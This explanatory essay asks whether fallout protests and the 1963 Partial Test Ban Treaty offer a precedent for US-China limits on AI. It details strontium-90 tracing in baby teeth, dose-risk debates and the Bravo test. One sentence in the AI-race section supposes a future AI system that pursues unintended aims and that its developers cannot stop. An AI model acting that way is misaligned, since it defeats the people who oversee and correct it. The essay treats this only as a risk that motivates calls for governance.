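# Fallout protests and the 1963 nuclear test ban as a precedent for public pressure in an AI race

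## Bomb tests, the 1963 treaty and the comparison with AI

In the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but kept the right to test underground. The treaty followed almost a decade of public worry about fallout, the radioactive material that a nuclear explosion throws into the air and that later settles on the ground. The two superpowers accepted it during an arms race, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis had brought them close to war. The treaty therefore appeals to people who want the United States and China to agree on limits to artificial intelligence (AI) and who hope that public pressure could help.

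### Why states tested

From its first series onward, the American test program was meant both to develop new weapons and to learn what nuclear explosions do to military equipment, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989), a study for the US Congress. The United Nations' *Ending Nuclear Testing* describes real explosions as necessary both for a state's first bomb and for any large improvement on it, such as the step from the fission bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, which also fuses light ones.

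Rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union made testing urgent. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. The United States exploded a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed nine months later. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, describes a steady military argument for continued testing. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (the agency in charge of American bombs), agreed with senior Pentagon officials that the country needed tests to stay ahead. As late as April 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, argued that superiority would come "only through an energetic test program in all environments". Generals under Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, also wanted to test.

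### Fallout and the two kinds of test

An atmospheric test is a nuclear explosion in the open air. It mixes soil and bomb debris with radioactive atoms and lifts the mixture as high as 50 miles, as the US Environmental Protection Agency explains in *Radioactive Fallout From Nuclear Weapons Testing*. Heavy particles drop near the site, while the lightest can circle the earth for years before they sink or rain brings them down. Fallout contains hundreds of radioactive substances, and most of them decay within minutes or days. A few last much longer, including cesium-137 and strontium-90, which each have a half-life (the time in which half of the atoms decay) of about 30 years. The body takes up strontium-90 as it does calcium, and scientists later looked for it in milk and in children's teeth. People far from a test site can take in such substances because they settle on pasture, animals eat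 the grass, and people eat or drink what the animals produce.

The higher a bomb explodes, the less of its debris falls nearby and the more spreads around the world. According to *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), by the UN's scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, about half of the strontium-90 from a surface explosion comes down locally or regionally, which can still mean several thousand kilometers downwind. The rest spreads around the world, as does practically all of the debris from a high enough explosion. The committee set the dividing line at 55 × Y^0.4 meters, where Y is the explosive force in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). For a one-megaton bomb, or 1,000 kilotons, that is roughly 870 meters.

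A bomb's explosive force is only a rough guide to its fallout, because strontium-90 and cesium-137 come from fission, not fusion. The largest bomb ever exploded, a Soviet test in 1961, had a force of 50 megatons, but only 3% of it came from fission. UNSCEAR counted 543 atmospheric tests by all countries, with a combined force of 440 megatons, of which 189 came from fission. Debris from about 160 of those 189 megatons went into worldwide fallout.

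An underground test can avoid nearly all of this if the rock contains the explosion. The chapter *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions* in *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* describes how this works. The explosion vaporizes the rock around it and forms a cavity full of steam and gas, which grows for a few tenths of a second until its pressure can no longer push the rock back. The surrounding rock, which the shock wave has driven outward, then springs inward and squeezes the cavity from every side, closing cracks that might have let gas escape. Within hours or days the roof usually falls in, and the cold rubble condenses the steam, so little pressure remains to drive radioactive gas to the surface. Plugs in the shaft block the most direct way out.

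American engineers first tried to contain an explosion completely on September 19, 1957, with a 1.7-kiloton test called Rainier. Nothing escaped, and the instruments still collected the data weapon designers wanted. The first rule for how deep to bury a bomb, in feet, was 300 times the cube root of its yield in kilotons, but the first test at exactly that depth, in October 1958, broke through to the surface. By the late 1980s the rule of thumb was 400 times the cube root, with a minimum of 600 feet, or about 2,100 feet for a 150-kiloton bomb.

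Underground tests were more expensive than atmospheric ones, and most were much smaller. They were also harder to identify from abroad, and much of the negotiation was about that difference. Other countries can collect the debris that an atmospheric test sends across borders, but a contained underground test sends out little except a tremor, which can resemble an earthquake.

### From the Bravo test to the treaty

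From 1951 to 1958 the United States carried out 166 atmospheric tests, the Soviet Union 82 and Britain 21. These are sums of the yearly figures in the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, which come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and include a few underwater tests. The three countries carried out 101 of the 269 tests in 1958, as they hurried to finish before a temporary halt. When the superpowers resumed testing in 1961, the Soviet Union tested mostly in the air and the United States mostly underground.

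| Years | American, atmospheric | Soviet, atmospheric | British, atmospheric | American, underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–1958 | 166 | 82 | 21 | 22 |
| 1959–1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961–1962 | 39 | 136 | 0 | 67 |

Most dates in the timeline below come from the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, a short official history.

- March 1, 1954: The United States explodes a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its force, about 15 megatons, is nearly twice what the designers expected. Fallout sickens the inhabitants of another atoll and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon.
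- April 2, 1954: Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, calls for a "stand still" agreement on testing, the first statesman to do so according to the United Nations.
- May 10, 1955: The Soviet Union proposes an end to tests as one part of a general disarmament plan.
- March 1958: The Soviet Union announces that it is stopping its own tests and asks the others to follow. American and British tests continue.
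- July and August 1958: Experts from eight countries meet in Geneva and agree on the technical outline of a monitoring system.
- October 31, 1958: The three nuclear powers open talks in Geneva. A moratorium, meaning a halt that each side observes without a binding treaty, takes hold in early November and lasts almost three years.
- 1959: Radioactive deposits turn up in wheat and milk in the northern United States, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* records.
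- February 13, 1960: France, which is not part of the moratorium, tests its first bomb.
- September 1, 1961: The Soviet Union resumes testing. The United States follows two weeks later underground, and in the spring of 1962 in the atmosphere.
- October 1962: The Cuban Missile Crisis.
- June 10, 1963: President Kennedy announces that the three powers will hold talks in Moscow, and promises that the United States will not be the first to resume atmospheric tests.
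- July 2, 1963: Khrushchev calls for a ban that leaves underground tests out.
- July 15 to 25, 1963: Negotiators in Moscow settle the text.
- August 5, 1963: The American, Soviet and British foreign ministers sign the treaty. The US Senate approves it on September 24 by 80 votes to 19, and it enters into force on October 10.

The three governments signed a short treaty. The *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1963) prohibits weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. The ban includes explosions for peaceful purposes because other countries could not easily have told them from weapon tests. Underground explosions remain legal unless they send radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country that conducts them. In the preamble, the parties state that they still seek a comprehensive ban, which would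 include underground tests, but the articles do not require one or limit how many bombs a country may build or own. The treaty has no end date, but a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk.

### The race to build AI

The AI race is a contest to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies do most of the work, and the American and Chinese governments treat the result as a matter of national power. As of late 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. Many politicians and journalists call this an arms race. Scholars are warier of the term, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons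 from nuclear history for AI. This is mainly because AI has uses across the whole economy, while a nuclear bomb is little more than a weapon. Scholars tend to write of a "technology race", which may include an arms race in military AI.

Some people fear that this race could end in catastrophe. One risk is misuse, since a model might give a small group the means to harm a whole society. Another is loss of control, in which developers build a system that surpasses people in most respects, find that it pursues aims they did not intend, and cannot stop it. A third is war between great powers, if one of them expects the other to gain a decisive advantage. Competition could worsen all three risks, because a developer that slows down to check its work may lose its lead. Hatz describes a mathematical model of such races by Stafford and colleagues, in which closely matched rivals are especially dangerous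 and investment in safety can raise the total risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner.

A catastrophe of this kind has not happened, so the people who fear it cannot point to its victims. Some of them hope that a warning shot, an AI incident short of catastrophe, could persuade people that a greater danger is real. *Go Mobilize*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about protests against AI, discusses the European campaigns against genetically modified food, in which a few "trigger events" moved public opinion quickly. It leaves open whether AI will produce such events.

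### The comparison in five steps

Fallout looks like a model for what such an event might set in motion. Put as an argument, the comparison runs as follows:

1. Someone measures a harm, or the thing that causes it, in a way that others can check.
2. Evidence traces the harm to a particular activity and to those who carry it out, which makes it an attributable harm.
3. The public learns of it and becomes alarmed.
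4. Political leaders feel the pressure and come to think that doing nothing will cost them more than acting.
5. Rival states agree on a limit.

In the 1950s and early 1960s, bomb tests left radioactive substances in food and in children's bodies. A protest movement grew in response, and governments that worried about opinion at home and abroad signed the 1963 treaty. The claim about AI is that a similar sequence could begin with a harm from AI and end with an agreement between the United States and China.

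Each step can fail separately, and in two ways, because the argument is both a history and a forecast. As history, it requires each of the five events to have helped cause the next, so a historian could accept that all five happened in the right order and still doubt that protest won the treaty. Sick fishermen may have alarmed people well before anyone had measured much radioactivity in milk. Leaders may have heard the protesters but signed for their own reasons. Kennedy, for one, wanted a test ban to slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, above all China.

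As a forecast, the argument could fail in other ways. A harm from AI might be hard to measure, or hard to trace to one model or company. People might hear of it but lose interest within a month. Leaders might share the alarm and still decide that falling behind a rival would be worse. Two governments might both want a limit but find none they could verify.

The forecast also becomes less likely with each step it requires. If, for illustration, each of the five steps had an 80% chance of following once the earlier ones were in place, the chance of all five happening would be about 33% (0.8⁵). At 90% a step, it would be about 59%. These figures apply only to this route. The United States and China could also reach an agreement without public alarm if both governments came to see a danger to themselves.

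## How strontium-90 was traced into children's teeth, and what harm it implied

Fallout could be measured and attributed, the first two steps of this argument, largely because it contained strontium-90. The substance hardly exists in nature, so chemists who found it in a child's tooth in the 1950s could be almost certain that it came from a bomb. It collects in bone, where its radiation can cause bone cancer and leukemia. Researchers in several countries traced it from the test sites into milk and from milk into children, but they could not identify any particular child it had made ill.

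### From the explosion to the bone

Rain and snow bring strontium-90 to the ground, where it moves with calcium from the soil into grass, then into cows' milk and a growing child's bones. Milk supplied about half of the strontium-90 in people's diet, according to *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet from about 1960 by the Committee for Nuclear Information, the St. Louis group that collected the teeth. In Japan, more than two-thirds came from rice.

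Scientists measured strontium-90 in strontium units, or picocuries per gram of calcium. A picocurie is a little over two radioactive decays a minute. Using the ratio to calcium let them compare a liter of milk, a baby's tooth and an adult's thigh bone, whatever the size of the sample. The ratio drops between the grass and the child because animals and people absorb and retain calcium more readily than strontium, so the drop also showed how much strontium the body kept out.

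Harold Rosenthal, the chemist who analyzed the St. Louis teeth, calculated this loss for each kind of tooth. An incisor, or front tooth, forms 32% of its crown before birth and 68% afterwards, writes Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, a paper from the early 1970s. He estimated that a pregnant woman's whole diet had 1.6 times the strontium-90 level of commercial milk, and that 18% of the level in her diet reached the child's tissues. A bottle-fed baby took up about 80% of the level in cow's milk. An incisor should therefore contain this fraction of the level in local milk:

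(0.32 × 1.6 × 0.18) + (0.68 × 0.8) ≈ 0.64

Rosenthal used 0.63, and a straight line fit the data well for the teeth of St. Louis children born from 1951 to 1963. A tooth was so a record of the milk a child drank in infancy. Bone is a poorer record because the body keeps replacing it, at up to 8% a year in the spine, while the crown of a tooth stays as it formed.

Strontium-90 could get into grass through the roots, from everything that had fallen since testing began, or directly from fresh fallout on the leaves. A 1962 paper from the Lamont Geological Observatory, *Strontium-90 in Man. Part V*, estimated both contributions from American data for 1959 and 1960:

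S = 0.65F + 0.12D

Here S is the level in milk in strontium units, F is the fallout during the growing season, and D is the total deposit in the soil at midseason. F and D are in millicuries of strontium-90 per square mile. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Strontium Program Quarterly Summary Report* (Hardy and Klein, 1959) lists readings from collectors on a roof in New York City. They caught about 8.7 millicuries per square mile from April to September 1958 (F), and the total since early 1954 had reached about 49 by the end of June (D). With these readings, the formula gives 5.7 units from fresh fallout and 5.9 from the soil.

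A halt in testing would therefore remove about half of the contamination quickly and leave the rest to fade over decades. The moratorium that began in late 1958 confirmed this, as the share from fresh fallout had dropped to about 15% by 1960. Levels in fetuses in eastern North America, which had peaked at 1.2 units, fell significantly in 1960 and 1961.

### What the governments measured

In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission and RAND, a research organization that worked for the US Air Force, began the secret Project SUNSHINE, the first large effort to trace strontium-90 through the world's population. An earlier study had identified strontium-90 as the most serious long-term danger from fallout. *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) explains that the Commission wanted to know how many weapons countries could explode, in tests or in a war, before the fallout endangered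 humanity. RAND's report, *Worldwide Effects of Atomic Weapons*, gave the answer as a "limit" in megatons. A later preface warned that new research had already changed the figures. Some corrections raised the limit, but Willard Libby, a chemist on the Commission, had recently arrived at a lower one.

The project needed human bones, especially from children. At a closed meeting in January 1955, Libby told colleagues that anyone who could "do a good job of body snatching" would be serving the country. The researchers gathered more than 1,500 samples and analyzed about 500. Many came from dead babies and young children in Europe and Australia whose parents had not consented. The public learned of the project in 1956 but did not learn about the lack of consent until decades later.

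Commission officials knew by November 1954 that fallout had reached American food. Alvarez and Mangano write that in that month the head of the Commission's biology and medicine division told advisers strontium-90 had increased in New York's milk. He also cautioned against using milk from heavily contaminated areas.

*Strontium-90 in man, II*, a 1958 paper in *Science*, reported that the skeletons of North American and European children contained about 0.7 strontium units on average, roughly ten times as much as those of adults. Small children were building their skeletons from contaminated food, whereas adults' bones had mostly formed before the tests. The paper estimated that children in the northeastern United States would have reached a peak of 2.9 units if testing had stopped in mid-1957. If testing continued at the rate of 1956 and 1957, the level in the bones of the region's population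 was expected to rise and eventually level off at 21 units.

Soviet scientists also took regular radiation readings near Leningrad, Moscow and Odessa from the mid-1950s, and their data showed roughly the same strontium-90 levels in western Russia as in the eastern United States. Later Soviet surveys covered milk in different districts in 1959 and human bone. *Soderzhanie strontsiya-90 v kostnoi tkani naseleniya SSSR*, for example, gives bone data for 1964. Both governments thus had evidence that their own children were absorbing fallout, and neither could keep out fallout from the other's tests.

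In the United States, official readings drew the most attention to St. Louis. The US Public Health Service tested milk in ten cities, and Hardy and Klein printed its results for the last three months of 1958. St. Louis had the highest strontium-90 level in November and December and the second-highest in October, after Fargo, North Dakota. These figures are in picocuries per liter of milk, not strontium units.

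| City | October 1958 | November 1958 | December 1958 |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis | 12.2 | 20.1 | 15.6 |
| Cincinnati | 8.6 | 15.2 | 9.6 |
| New York | 9.5 | 8.8 | 7.9 |
| Austin | 5.1 | 3.7 | 2.6 |

Strontium-90 levels in the teeth of St. Louis children were fairly typical of the middle of the country, although the city became known as a "hot spot" for being the worst of only ten cities. Rosenthal compared incisors from several regions. For children born in 1957, teeth from Indianapolis and Chicago had 99% of the St. Louis level, and teeth from East Texas and New Orleans had 123%. Toronto had 70% and California 55%. Some of these averages rest on only three to seven samples, but they make it unlikely that St. Louis was a special case.

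### The Baby Tooth Survey

In August 1958 Herman Kalckar, a biochemist at Johns Hopkins University, proposed in the journal *Nature* that health agencies everywhere should collect baby teeth and measure their radioactivity. He wanted to know the exposure of what he called "the most sensitive section of any population, namely, the children". Project SUNSHINE had taken bones from the dead to get human samples. Baby teeth were easier to collect because children shed them naturally and parents could knowingly donate them.

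The Committee for Nuclear Information in St. Louis took up the idea that December. Scientists, doctors and other residents had founded it in the spring of 1958 to inform the public about radiation. In its booklet, the committee called the teeth that children were then shedding "an irreplaceable source of scientific information". Those teeth had formed around 1950, before the large tests and most of the fallout, so they would provide a baseline. Scientists would lose part of that baseline each year that no one collected the teeth.

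The Committee aimed to collect about 50,000 teeth a year because each tooth held so little strontium-90. At 0.2 strontium units, a gram of calcium produces less than one decay every two minutes, and an incisor contains only a fraction of a gram. Chemists therefore had to grind many teeth together, and the teeth in a batch had to be alike. Volunteers recorded the type of tooth, the child's date of birth, where the mother lived during pregnancy, where the child lived in infancy, and whether the baby was breast-fed or bottle-fed, all of which affect the result. A second molar, for instance, forms 95% of its crown after birth, so it reflects the milk the baby drank much more than an incisor does.

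Parents got forms from schools, libraries and drugstores, and each child who sent a tooth received a button with the words "I Gave My Tooth to Science". In one month in the spring of 1960, the Committee collected 10,000 teeth. By the time the collection ended in 1970, it had about 320,000.

Washington University's dental school analyzed the teeth. The US Public Health Service paid for the laboratory with a grant of $197,454, so the federal government funded an independent check on the effects of its own weapon tests. The Missouri Encyclopedia describes a radiation counter shielded by two 250-pound steel plates from the hull of a First World War battleship. Steel that old is useful as shielding because it contains no fallout. The laboratory began work only in 1961, more than two years after the first teeth arrived.

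### What the teeth showed, and when

Louise Reiss, the physician who directed the survey, published the first results in *Science* on November 24, 1961. Children born in 1951 had about 0.17 strontium units in their teeth, those born in 1952 about 0.20, and those born in 1954 about 0.57, a 3.4-fold rise over three years. Alvarez and Mangano quote her figures for bottle-fed children alone, which rose 3.1-fold, from 0.188 in the second half of 1951 to 0.588 in the second half of 1954. Her paper also showed that a city could collect teeth on this scale.

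In April 1963, four months before the foreign ministers signed the treaty, Rosenthal and his colleagues published a second set of results, which showed a sevenfold rise in strontium-90 between the teeth of children born in 1951 and those of children born in 1957. Rytomaa notes in *Strontium-90 in Deciduous Teeth Collected in Helsinki from Children Born in 1956-1963* that these first St. Louis analyses covered births from 1949 to 1957.

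Because the starting figure is so small, the calculated size of the rise depends heavily on it. Rosenthal's later paper gives 2.79 units for St. Louis incisors from 1957. Compared with Reiss's 0.188, that would be a fifteenfold rise, whereas the 1963 paper found a sevenfold rise over the same period. The two papers may have grouped the teeth differently. Either way, the absolute figures are a better guide than the multiples.

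Popular accounts give a much larger figure. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*, the average St. Louis child born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in the teeth as a child born in 1950. That is plausible, since Rosenthal found that incisors peaked at 10.6 units for children born in late 1963 and early 1964, 56 times Reiss's figure for late 1951. But nobody could have measured this increase by the time the ministers met in Moscow on August 5, 1963. Some of the children had not been born, and because children start to lose their incisors at about six, the teeth of those born in 1963 could not be measured until about 1969.

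| Published | Births compared | Rise in strontium-90 |
|---|---|---|
| November 1961 | 1951 and 1954 | about threefold |
| April 1963 | 1951 and 1957 | sevenfold |
| 1969 | 1950 and 1963 | 20- to 80-fold |

The survey may have influenced Kennedy's decision, but the fifty-fold figure did not. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the survey announced a thirty-fold rise in 1963, which does not fit the paper of that year either. If someone did announce it, the figure was probably a projection from milk or a measurement of some other tissue, since children born after about 1957 had not yet shed their baby teeth.

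Milk and fetal tissue gave more up-to-date evidence than baby teeth. The average level in St. Louis milk reached 38 units in June 1963, the highest monthly figure on record there, as fallout from the huge test series of 1961 and 1962 came down. Rosenthal, Austin and colleagues avoided the six-year wait for baby teeth to fall out by examining tooth buds and jawbones from fetuses aborted in the St. Louis area from 1961 to 1966. Fetal levels kept rising after the treaty and peaked at 6.1 units in the second half of 1964, about six months after the peak in milk.

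### Tracing the contamination to the tests

Strontium-90 levels in children's teeth also followed the timing of nuclear tests. *Strontium-90 in Deciduous Teeth Collected in Northern Finland* (Rytomaa, 1972) reports that in parts of the region, levels rose steadily for children born from 1952 to 1958, stayed flat for those born from 1959 to 1961, and jumped for those born in 1962 and 1963. The plateau largely coincides with the testing moratorium, and the jump with the tests that followed it. Finland had no nuclear weapons and lay thousands of kilometers from St. Louis, so a local cause in either place could not explain both records.

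Chemists could tell one country's fallout from another's, at least in bulk. Fission also produces strontium-89, which has a half-life of only about 50 days, so the ratio of strontium-89 to strontium-90 gives the approximate age of the debris. From isotope ratios and rainfall records, American researchers worked out that the Soviet tests of October 1958 had sent more fallout to New York City than earlier series had. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Fallout from USSR 1961 Nuclear Tests* attributes to the 1961 tests about 40% of the lifetime bone dose that American children born in 1962 would receive from all testing up to then.

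The Commission had an obvious interest in that finding, since it made the Soviet Union responsible for much of the problem. The Commission also put the total dose at only about one-fiftieth of the federal guide for normal peacetime operations. Its critics could accept both figures, because their disagreement with the Commission was about what such a small dose does to people.

### Whether a small dose does harm

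The linear no-threshold model is the assumption that radiation risk rises in proportion to dose, with no dose low enough to be harmless. It makes the number of victims easy to calculate:

cases = number of people × average dose × risk per unit of dose

If harm is proportional to dose, a dose of 1 unit to each of a million people causes as many cases as a dose of 1,000 units to each of a thousand people. But if doses below some threshold are harmless, and that threshold is above 1 unit, the million people suffer nothing. Fallout gave a tiny dose to about three billion people, so the estimated toll ranged from zero to hundreds of thousands depending on whether a threshold was assumed.

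The argument for the model came mostly from genetics. A single ionization, the knocking of an electron out of an atom, can alter a gene, so even the weakest radiation should cause some mutations. The argument was less direct for cancer, because scientists had to extrapolate from larger doses, such as those received by radiologists, who had an unusually high rate of leukemia. They could not count the cancers caused by fallout, because any increase would be too small to detect among the far greater number of cancers with other causes.

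Edward Teller, the physicist who led the push for the American hydrogen bomb, argued that fallout at American levels was close to harmless. Supporters of testing often compared it with natural radiation. By one estimate of the time, strontium-90 gave young children's bones about 2 milliroentgens a year, compared with 150 to 200 from natural sources, or 1 to 2% extra. (A roentgen is an older unit of radiation dose, about a hundredth of today's sievert.) Teller also argued that more tests were needed to develop "clean" bombs, which would get nearly all their energy from fusion and leave little fallout. According to von Hippel (2022), in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, this argument persuaded President Eisenhower for a time.

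Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning American chemist, multiplied the small risk by the number of people who would face it. Writing in *Science* in 1958, he estimated that carbon-14 from 30 megatons of tests would cause 55,000 children to be born with gross physical or mental defects. He also estimated 170,000 stillbirths and 425,000 deaths of embryos and newborns. Carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, has a half-life of about 5,700 years, so nearly all of these children would be born in the distant future.

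Much of this dispute would have remained even if the two men had agreed on every measurement. An increase of 1% over natural radiation sounds negligible, but the same exposure can mean tens of thousands of damaged children. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov answered the comparison with natural radiation by pointing out that two world wars had added less than 10% to the century's death rate, which did not make war normal.

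Later research supports Pauling's side on cancer more than on heredity. Von Hippel writes that the linear model is now standard for estimating risks at low doses, and that the US National Academies used it in a 2006 review. In that review, the Academies noted that studies of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors had found no demonstrable genetic harm. They estimated the hereditary risk for the first generation, from other evidence, at 0.3 to 0.47% per sievert, and the cancer risk at 5 to 20%.

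### Sakharov's calculation

The most instructive estimate came from inside the Soviet weapons program. Sakharov had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and a Soviet colleague, O. I. Leipunskii, had just shown what was wrong with the idea of a clean one. Fusion releases neutrons, and when nitrogen in the air captures them it turns into carbon-14. In June 1958, Sakharov (1958), in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, worked out the consequences of exploding one megaton of any design:

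1. The explosion releases about 2.25 × 10²⁶ neutrons, and nearly all of them produce carbon-14.
2. Natural carbon-14 shows how the new atoms will spread. Cosmic rays make it at a known rate, and a gram of living carbon gives off a known number of decays. From these figures, Sakharov calculated that the carbon-14 from one megaton will produce about 4.5 million decays in each gram of carbon before it is gone.
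3. Carbon makes up 18% of the body. The decays add up to 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ roentgens for each place in the population, summed over all the generations that will fill it.
4. For a future population of 30 billion, the total is about 22 million person-roentgens.
5. One roentgen causes hereditary disease in about one person in 10,000, which gives 2,200 cases. Cancer and other effects triple the number, to 6,600.

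Sakharov calculated the risk in the last step by assuming that mutations caused hereditary disease in 2% of births, and that natural radiation, at 10 roentgens in a lifetime, caused 5% of the mutations. Dividing 0.02 × 0.05 by 10 gives a risk of one in 10,000 per roentgen.

Sakharov estimated 6,600 "victims" per megaton, counting people with hereditary disease as well as those who die, though the figure is often quoted as deaths alone. He expected the cases to be spread over about 8,000 years. That means about 0.8 cases a year worldwide per megaton at first (6,600 ÷ 8,000), with the rate slowly declining as the carbon-14 decays. For the 50 megatons he believed countries had already exploded, the initial rate was about 40 cases a year.

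These figures leave out strontium-90 and cesium-137. Sakharov thought the two would add half as many cases again, bringing the total to about 10,000 per megaton, and that the extra cases would occur among people then alive and the next generation. For 50 megatons, the extra cases come to about 165,000 people. Spread over 60 years, that is about 2,750 a year worldwide, at a time when about 50 million people died each year. No health service could have noticed an increase of that size. Sakharov saw this as the central moral problem. "The crime cannot be punished," he wrote, because nobody could prove that radiation had caused any specific death.

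Sakharov's estimate has held up well, partly because his errors cancel out. He assumed three times as many future people as the United Nations did, but a much lower risk of cancer. Von Hippel repeated the calculation for all 440 megatons that countries eventually exploded in the air. Sakharov's method gives about 3 million serious health effects from carbon-14 for that total. Von Hippel used the United Nations' figure for the total dose to humanity, 26 million person-sieverts, and the National Academies' cancer risk, and got 1.3 to 5.2 million. Both results depend on the linear model and on guesses about medicine and population thousands of years from now. Von Hippel also notes that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels has since diluted the carbon-14 and reduced the dose.

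By the same figures, all the fission products together, including strontium-90, account for about 4 million person-sieverts, less than a sixth of the dose from carbon-14. Von Hippel explains that fission products received more attention because they had no natural background and laboratories could easily detect them, while the tests raised the natural level of carbon-14 by only about 2%. In the short run, there was some reason to worry more about fission products, since people have already received most of the dose from them, while 90% of the dose from carbon-14 will come after 2050.

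### The search for victims

Near the test sites, doctors could identify people injured by fallout because the doses were so large and so few people were exposed. After the Bravo test in 1954, more than 80 Marshall Islanders received doses high enough to damage tissue, and government studies later found a high rate of thyroid disease among the islanders.

For everyone else there are only estimates. Alvarez and Mangano summarize three for the United States:

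- In the late 1990s the National Cancer Institute estimated that radioactive iodine from tests in Nevada had caused between 11,300 and 212,000 thyroid cancers among Americans exposed before the age of 20.
- The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later attributed about 15,000 fatal cancers to worldwide fallout, among Americans alive between 1951 and 2000.
- In 2017 the economist Keith Meyers used estimates of iodine in milk from the Nevada tests to put excess deaths from 1951 to 1973 at 395,000 to 695,000.

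These estimates cover different kinds of fallout and illness, so they do not strictly contradict one another. Still, the upper end of the Cancer Institute's range is 19 times the lower end, and Meyers's lowest figure is 26 times that of the Centers for Disease Control. The Centers' estimate of 15,000 deaths would average about 300 a year, in a country where cancer killed several hundred thousand people annually. Doctors would have had no way to tell which patients' cancers were caused by fallout.

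The survey's founders had hoped to follow the children for 10 or 15 years but never did, in part because the laboratory could not measure single teeth accurately. In the early 1970s, after about a decade of work on the subject, Rosenthal wrote that the biological effects of such levels of strontium-90 were unknown.

In 2001, staff at Washington University found tens of thousands of untested teeth in a storage unit and gave them to the Radiation and Public Health Project, a small group critical of nuclear power. Its director, Joseph Mangano, and Janette Sherman published a study of some of the teeth in 2011, comparing incisors from 20 men who had died of cancer by age 50 with incisors from 40 men who were healthy at that age. All the men had been bottle-fed, and those who died had been born between 1958 and 1960. The dead men's teeth contained more than twice as much strontium-90 as the healthy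 men's, a statistically significant difference.

Few experts accepted this as evidence that fallout had killed the men. Stephen Musolino, a radiation specialist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, said the study confused correlation with causation. Before the study came out in 2011, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had found "little or no credibility" in the group's work. Other critics cited small samples, missing control groups and a failure to consider other causes of cancer. Most of the criticism of the group concerned its claims that nuclear power plants raise strontium-90 levels and cancer rates nearby, so it is a reason to distrust the group's methods in general rather than a rebuttal of this study.

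A rough calculation gives a more direct reason to doubt the result. St. Louis incisors from 1958 averaged about 3.5 strontium units, which by Sakharov's conversion gives bone about 9 milliroentgens a year. A child with twice the average would have received an extra 9 milliroentgens a year, or about 90 over ten years. Even the National Academies' highest risk figure, applied as though the whole body had received that extra dose, gives an added chance of cancer of less than one in 5,000. Such a small risk could hardly produce a twofold difference between 20 dead men and 40 healthy ones. Either strontium-90 is far more dangerous than the standard model implies, or the difference comes from chance or some other difference between the groups. With so few teeth, the second explanation is much more likely. Nobody has tried to replicate the result.

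A larger study is under way. In 2019 Marc Weisskopf, a professor of public health at Harvard, obtained a five-year federal grant to study heavy metals in a sample of 1,000 of the stored teeth. His team is now tracing donors and asking them about their health, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *St. Louis Baby Tooth* page. The researchers are interested in how a range of early-life exposures affect aging and disease, and fallout is only one possible topic. The collection holds nearly 100,000 teeth from people born between 1946 and 1965, so it could support a much better test than the one in 2011. If donors with more strontium-90 in their teeth turn out to have had more cancer, researchers could estimate how many cases fallout had caused in the group, but they still could not identify which ones.

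## How fallout became a cause for mass protest

Protest against nuclear testing began with visibly ill people in 1954, seven years before Louise Reiss published the first tooth results. Strontium-90 in milk became a public cause only later, when scientists, peace groups and parents took it up.

### The Bravo test and the Lucky Dragon

The Bravo bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons, when American scientists had expected about 6, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The State Department's official history implies a forecast of about 8. The scientists had set the bomb on a coral reef, and the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024) estimates that the explosion vaporized 10 million tons of coral, sand and water. Radioactive ash from the reef fell on nearby atolls. A government report in 2013 concluded that the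 volcano-like explosion itself had dumped the fallout there, although officials had blamed a change in the wind.

American forces evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders. The people of Rongelap, 110 miles from the test, waited two days for help, although Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission later wrote that they had left "immediately". The exposed islanders suffered nausea and vomiting, then skin lesions and hair loss. American doctors treated them under a secret program, Project 4.1, and also used the accident to study what fallout does to people. Project staff could discuss it only with people who had a "need to know", according to the National Security Archive. On April 20, island leaders petitioned the United Nations for an end to tests there or, failing that, precautions and compensation. The US government called these suggestions "eminently reasonable" but kept testing.

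The rest of the world learned about the fallout from a Japanese fishing boat. According to the National Security Archive, the Lucky Dragon returned to port on March 14 with 23 contaminated men, who had been 14 miles outside the official danger area. The US Navy had drawn that area to keep out spies, without considering fallout. It then made the area ten times as large, which shut Japanese crews out of good fishing grounds. Later research put the crew's dose at 290 roentgens, about 74 times the limit for the Commission's staff. For security reasons, American specialists would not tell the men's doctors what was in the ash. One of the crew, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September, and the United States sent his widow a check for a million yen, or $2,800. In January 1955 it paid Japan $2 million for the losses from Bravo and other tests.

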